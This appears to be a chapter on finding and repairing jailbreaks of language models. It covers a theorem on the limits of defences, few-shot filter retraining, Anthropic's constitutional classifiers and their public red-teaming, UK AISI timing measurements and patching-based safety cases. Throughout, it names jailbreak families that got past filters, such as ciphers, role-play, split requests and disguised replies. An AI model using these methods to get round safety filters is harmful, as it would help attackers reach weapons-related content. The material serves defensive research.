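On a new map of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bhatt and colleagues measured $L$ as 23.63, and one defence they simulated there had a $K$ of 1.05, so the product is about 24.8. With $\tau = 0.5$, the right-hand side of the inequality falls to 0 at a distance of $0.5/24.8$, or about 0.02, from $z$. Every score is at least 0 and a grid cell is 0.04 wide, so the bound gives no information about prompts more than about half a cell from $z$.

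A more basic problem is that the inequality keeps scores from falling far below the threshold, but a failure is a score above it. For example, let prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, with each prompt's score equal to its position. A defence that moves every prompt above 0.5 to 0.5 satisfies all the assumptions, yet it removes the whole basin because no prompt then scores above 0.5.

For failures to survive, the theory needs a further condition, which Bhatt and colleagues spell out. Let $\ell$ be the most that the defence changes the score per unit of distance it moves a prompt. It moves $x$ by at most $(K+1)\delta$, because $x$ is $\delta$ from $z$ and $D(x)$ is at most $K\delta$ from $z$. Any prompt with

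$$f(x) > \tau + \ell(K+1)\delta$$

therefore still fails afterwards. This is correct, and the team has checked the proofs by computer, but the condition depends on the defence being inefficient. Since the score rises by at most $L\delta$ between $z$ and $x$, no prompt can meet the condition when $\ell = L$, which is the case for a defence that somewhere lowers the score as steeply as it ever changes. What remains is a much milder statement: a defence that lowers scores slowly will miss failures in places where the score rises quickly.

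Bhatt and colleagues tested this on their map of GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which 66 of 82 filled cells failed. The simulated defence with a $K$ of 1.05 moved every prompt almost at right angles to the direction that lowers the score fastest. According to the theorem, three particular cells would still fail, and they did, along with 65 others. They also simulated defences that moved prompts towards safe cells by a limited number of grid steps. The number of cells that still failed was 55 with one step, 29 with three, 3 with five and none with eight. These defences don't contradict the theorem, because they make sudden jumps, but they show how easily a defence can avoid the theorem's limits.

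It doesn't apply to real prompts either, because text is made of separate symbols and no gradual path leads from one sentence to another. Bhatt and colleagues draw a smooth surface through the measured scores, which is always possible, but a defence only has to handle the prompts that people can type. Numerical representations of text may not be smooth either. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) devised a statistical test of whether the space around each token is flat and smooth, and found that it often is not.

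For discrete prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a defence that makes every output safe and leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a drawback, since a defence can do this by replacing every harmful request with the same harmless sentence. They state that their results don't cover safety training, filters that reject prompts, or checks on the model's output.

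Bhatt and colleagues simulated defences only by moving prompts around a finished map and looking up the scores already recorded there. A real defence has to face a new search, which might find other failures in cells that seem safe.

Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse 1,200 prompts from their grids. On 300 similar prompts held back from training, the rate of harmful answers fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the prompts in the new grid drew harmful answers 39% of the time.

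## Repairing jailbreaks from a few examples

Developers who discover a new jailbreak usually have only one or a few prompts that use it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether so few examples are enough to block similar prompts. Their best repair, using one example of each of six jailbreak strategies, cut the success rate of those strategies more than 240-fold and the success rate of variants not used in the repair more than 15-fold.

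### One example of each of six strategies

Peng and colleagues repaired Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that checks each prompt before a chat model receives it. This filter protected GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each jailbreak strategy, the team used one version in the repair and saved a variant for testing.

| Strategy | Change in the unseen variant |
|---|---|
| Rewording a request repeatedly with another model's help | Added translation, misspellings and random characters |
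| Hiding a request in a table or program to complete | Used a paragraph to complete instead |
| Asking for a warning in place of a refusal | Added a second instruction |
| Filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Used more examples |
| Approaching the subject over several turns | Encoded each turn |
| Writing the request in a cipher | Used a different code |

The repair began with a step they call proliferation. They gave a language model the known example and had it summarise the strategy, then write a new prompt that applied the strategy to a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy, some of which did not produce the intended request. In one case, the model was supposed to write a request for a bomb but wrote one for a device to warn the neighbourhood of an emergency.

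The team then trained the filter on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Finally, they adjusted the filter's threshold to keep the system's refusal rate on the training data unchanged.

The test prompts made different harmful requests from the training prompts. Attack success fell by an average of 99.6% across the three chat models for the same strategies and by 93.6% for the variants. In terms of the repair arithmetic, six examples nearly cleared six patch regions, although about one in 15 of the variant attacks that had worked before still succeeded.

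### Five ways to use the same examples

Peng and colleagues compared retraining the filter with four other repairs that used the same prompts. The first, pattern matching, blocked any prompt that matched a text pattern written by a language model. The second trained a linear classifier on embeddings of the prompts. The third left the filter unchanged but gave it the five most similar known jailbreaks each time it checked a prompt. The fourth added a sentence to the user's prompt to remind the chat model of its principles.

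Pattern matching worked well on the strategies it came from, cutting attack success more than 15-fold after one example of each. Both it and the embedding classifier did much worse on the variants. Retraining the filter gave the best results on both the original strategies and the variants, and its performance dropped much less between the two. We would expect this if the members of a family share a method rather than a set of words. A text pattern can only match wording, but a language model can learn to recognise a method, such as hiding a request inside another task.

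The generated prompts were essential to this. When the team trained the filter on copies of the one known example instead, attacks still worked 12% of the time, averaged over the original strategies and their variants. With 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Seeing many versions of a jailbreak with different requests and wording lets the filter learn which features matter, which it can't do from a single example. The extra prompts helped pattern matching and the embedding classifier less, only about halving the success rate of attacks against them.

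The number of generated prompts mattered more than their quality. Switching from the weakest generating model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) lowered the attack success rate against the retrained filter by about 40%, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones.

### How far the 15-fold figure can be trusted

Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, and some of the changes resemble attacks in the filter's training set. The variant of the rewording attack added translation, misspellings and random characters, which the hidden-request attack in the training set also used. The variant of the gradual approach encoded its messages, and the training set included requests in other codes. So the filter may have caught some variants because they resembled a different strategy it was trained on.

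The original filter always caught the attack that fills the prompt with harmful examples, so the team added text to each example telling the filter that the message was safe. The retrained filter may have learned to recognise this text, which also appeared in the variant.

The variants also stayed fixed while the filter changed, and nobody looked for a way around the repaired filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the repair might design attacks to exploit it. The repairs to KataGo and to Llama 2 in the grid experiment also looked nearly complete until researchers searched for new attacks. The 15-fold figure therefore shows how far a repair extends beyond its examples, but gives little idea of how long an attacker would need to find a gap in it.

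Retraining only slightly raised refusals of harmless WildChat prompts, but the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, so the filter may refuse harmless prompts more often in other kinds of conversation.

### Filters trained from written categories

A developer can also try to define a failure family by the harmful content of the reply, whatever method the attacker uses to get it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters built this way. The company writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard (permitted) and recipes for mustard gas (forbidden). Its model Claude then writes many prompts and replies for each category. Anthropic translates these and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, then uses them to train one filter that checks users' prompts and another that checks the model's replies.

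Anthropic invited outsiders to break a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that gets detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

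An improved version of the filters raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. It required 23.7% more computation. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a filtered system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because that participant had supplied parts of one answer and changed the method for several questions.

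The most successful methods included encoding, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. These are broad, familiar types of jailbreak, and Anthropic had rewritten its training examples in the style of known jailbreaks. As with KataGo's rings, training on some examples of a familiar type did not fix every failure of that type.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so the results don't show whether it could have closed each gap after the first person found it.

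### Repairing the filters themselves

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic repaired two weaknesses in this design. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces, scattered them through harmless text and had the model put them back together, so the filter on prompts missed the request. Others had the model disguise its reply, sometimes so thoroughly that no one could understand it without seeing the prompt, which the filter on replies was not given.

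Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, a single filter that checks the reply together with the prompt. Training on more disguises might have blocked some of them, but the exchange classifier addresses a cause that many disguises share. It also makes split requests easier to detect, because the model often reassembles the pieces in its reply.

Testers attacked four successive systems, with eight target questions for each. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

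| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Those that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of high-risk jailbreaks, from 18.7 to 8.9 per million attempts. Attackers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four jailbreaks that got the first system to answer every question, and 100 hours to find the one that did so on the system with the exchange classifier.

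Attackers found only one high-risk jailbreak in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but such a small count leaves the true rate uncertain. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a split at least as favourable to the last one about 15% of the time. The same comparison gives about 4.5% for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. The questions, the rewards and the models behind the filters also changed between tests. The improvement is probably real, but these counts don't show its size precisely.

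For the third system, the result depended on who was searching. Participants in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts and found no jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Filters that miss different attacks

The final system's first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the chat model's own activations. Since the chat model has already computed them, the probe adds almost no cost. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter, and the system then combines the scores of the two:

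$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{filter}}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. A probe and a separate filter together stopped more attacks than two separate filters, even though all were trained on similar data. The two separate filters' scores were also more strongly correlated with each other than with the probe's. A second filter helps most when it misses different attacks from the first, and these results suggest that filters of the same type tend to miss the same ones, much as jailbreaks transfer between similar chat models.

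These tests used recorded attacks, so the attackers had no chance to respond to the combined system.

Jailbreaks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers less reliable, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two combinations of splitting and disguise on Claude Opus 4, using a difficult multiple-choice science test. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other; guessing would score about 25%. Because the loss varied so much between the two, they expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

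### How long experts need

Jailbreak counts are hard to compare when attackers tested systems for different lengths of time, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert used a publicly known weakness to find a method for getting answers about biological misuse in 10 minutes. On the second, this took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new method.

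AISI attributes such progress to better safety training, extra filters and faster repair of known universal jailbreaks. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, but it does show that the first system was vulnerable to an already published attack, while breaking the second took original work.

Yet UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The findings cover two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

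Protection also varied by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have concentrated their filters on the most dangerous subjects, and a filter trained to recognise one kind of content may miss another. So even when a repair blocks many jailbreak methods for questions about biological weapons, the same methods may still work for other requests.

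Greater general ability also doesn't seem to make models much safer. AISI found that scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It concluded that safety depends mainly on how much effort developers put into defences.

### Fast patching as a safeguard

Developers who can't find every jailbreak before release may still be able to repair each one before anyone does serious harm with it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes this approach in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's hypothetical developer collects jailbreaks from its filters, the internet and a reward programme. Every 24 hours, it adds new ones to the training data and updates both the chat model and the filters.

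The argument concerns novices who would need at least two weeks, and many answers from the model, to cause large-scale harm. Safeguards protect against these people by taking up their time. Suppose that a novice makes $Q$ useful requests a day, and let $E(r)$ be the total extra time needed to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests. If $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$ with an unprotected model, the chance with a protected model satisfies

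$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The attacker can reach the same chance of success but needs $E(r)$ longer. The developer estimates $E(r)$ by paying skilled people to attack the system, then works out how many novices would give up before reaching that point.

How much patching adds to $E(r)$ depends on how far each patch generalises. For example, suppose that a developer patches every jailbreak within a day, and that an attacker needs 90 answers, gets three from each jailbreak before it is patched, and takes seven hours to find a new family of jailbreaks. If every patch clears a whole family, the attacker has to find 30 families, which takes 210 hours. If a patch stops only the exact wording and a 10-minute edit gets around it, the attacker needs seven hours for the first jailbreak and less than five for the other 29 combined,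 or about 12 hours in total.

Clymer and colleagues suggest testing this directly. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer would make several edited versions of it, give each one to a different tester, and see how far the testers get while patching continues. This would be a harder test than the one in *Rapid Response*, because the testers could respond to each patch. They also propose patching after every three successful requests during tests, without waiting for the 24 hours. Otherwise a tester with one good jailbreak could get all the answers in an afternoon, before patching had any effect.

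Developers can only patch a jailbreak after it is discovered, so an attacker who keeps one private and avoids the filters can continue to use it, however well the eventual patch would generalise. The safety case allows for a sudden failure of the safeguards by giving the developer a month to respond. In one simulation, the risk exceeded the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. Clymer and colleagues stress that the numbers in their model are highly uncertain, and that the argument does not suit harms an attacker could cause with only a few answers. Peng and colleagues similarly note that rapid repair works best when each failure does little damage.

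Patching is also impossible once developers have released a model's weights, because anyone can keep using the old copy and switch off its filters.

### What rising effort says about the remaining failures

The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours suggests that developers are blocking large families of jailbreaks. Most attackers would try publicly known methods first, so blocking those removes much of the practical risk even if many obscure methods remain. The retrained filter in *Rapid Response* and the exchange classifier both show that one repair can cover many prompts that developers never collected.

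But a 40-fold increase in search time could occur with either a fixed number of failure families or a long tail of ever rarer ones. If there are 40 families, all equally hard to find, an attacker needs 40 times as long to find one when only one is left as when all 40 are open. After the last one is repaired, every search fails. With a long tail, search time also rises because the easiest families are found and repaired first, but there is always another one to find.

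Testers keep discovering jailbreaks, which favours the long tail, though not decisively, since a finite list may be unfinished. The kinds of jailbreak they discover are more informative. Encoding and word substitution worked in the public demonstration of 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues again describe disguised replies and substituted words as weaknesses of that generation of filters. Attackers were still finding new members of old families, so each of these families contained more than one patch region. Giving the filter the prompt as well as the reply removed a cause that many of these jailbreaks shared, but the rate of high-risk jailbreaks fell by only about half.

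An ordinary search may now find no jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. For the two that held, the result sets a lower limit on the cost of an attack but can't show whether any jailbreaks remain. The third Anthropic system had also gone through 569,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, but experts with better tools then found some.
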